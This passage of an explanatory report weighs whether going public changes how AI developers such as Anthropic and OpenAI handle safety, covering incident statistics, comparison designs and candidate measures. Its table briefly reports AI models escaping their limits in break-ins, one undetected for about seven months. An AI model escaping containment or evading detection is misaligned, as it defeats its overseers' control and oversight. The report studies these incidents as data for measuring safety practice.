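Four AI developers had listed by early December 2026. Zhipu and MiniMax, both Chinese, began trading in Hong Kong in January, SpaceX followed in June, and Anthropic had been trading for about two weeks. Four companies, all listed for less than a year, provide little evidence of whether a listing changes how a company treats safety, especially since the change in injuries in the buyout study didn't appear until the second year.

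Other factors also make the effect of a listing hard to isolate. SpaceX merged with xAI only four months before it listed, so a change in how xAI tests its models could come from the merger. Zhipu and MiniMax have different regulators from the American companies. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February and released two models ten days before its shares began trading. If its directors already had the listing in mind, 2026 is a poor baseline for measuring the listing's effect.

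Even a large effect would be hard to detect at first. Suppose each of the four companies averaged one serious incident a year before listing and two a year afterwards. Together they would have four incidents in the year before listing and eight in the year after. If listing made no difference, at least eight of the twelve would fall in the year after listing about 19% of the time. Over four years on each side, the totals would be 16 and 32, and at least 32 of the 48 would fall after listing by chance less than 2% of the time.

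But that calculation would show only that incidents had increased, which could also happen because models became more capable. To separate the effect of the listing from the effect of capability, researchers need to compare the company with a similar developer that stayed private.

### Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI

OpenAI is the obvious company to compare with Anthropic. It sells similar products, is subject to the same state safety laws, and filed a confidential draft registration statement in the same month. Its filing makes it similar to the companies in Bernstein's study that filed to go public and then withdrew.

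Altman said safety was one of OpenAI's reasons for waiting to go public, which weakens the comparison with Anthropic. If OpenAI turns out to be more careful, its concern for safety could explain both its caution and its decision to wait. Bernstein used stock market movements to avoid this problem, but that method can't work with only two companies.

OpenAI also plans to list in 2027, which would end the comparison within about a year but provide a second test. If OpenAI's safety record worsened after it listed, while the record of Anthropic, already a listed company, stayed the same, the listing would be a more likely cause than an industry-wide change.

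Several measures could be useful, and some already have a starting point from 2026.

| Measure | Starting point | What could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety's share of research computing | About 6% at Anthropic in one week of July | The company decides what counts as safety |
| Time taken to notice that a model has escaped its limits | About seven months at Anthropic for a break-in in January; 15 minutes at OpenAI in September | The slowest discoveries enter the record last |
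| Releases held back | Mythos at Anthropic; GPT-6.1 Astra at OpenAI | Companies can delay a model without telling anyone |
| Departures of safety staff | Not established | People may leave because they can finally sell their shares |

The number of incidents a company reports would be a poor measure, by itself, of how it treats safety. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because it widened its search, and a less careful company would have reported three. New York and Illinois will also start requiring incident reports in January 2027, so reports could increase at both listed and private developers.

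Counting releases can also mislead. *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015), a summary of a marketing study, reports that companies tend to launch more new products after an IPO, but that these products are more conservative. A listed developer might therefore release more models while changing less in each. The time between the end of training and the release, and how much of that time was spent on safety tests, would be more informative.

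Researchers could also repeat Caskey and Ozel's test within a single company. If a listed developer shortened its safety tests in quarters when it barely met its revenue forecast, that would be fairly strong evidence of market pressure. Researchers would need each test's start and end dates, which developers could publish in their system cards with little effort. Collecting enough data would take a long time, because each company has only four quarters a year.

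A useful comparison would probably need at least two years of data from both before and after a listing, and preferably four. For Anthropic, that comparison will be possible in late 2028 at the earliest. OpenAI's directors expect to list in 2027, so they will have to decide before it is available.
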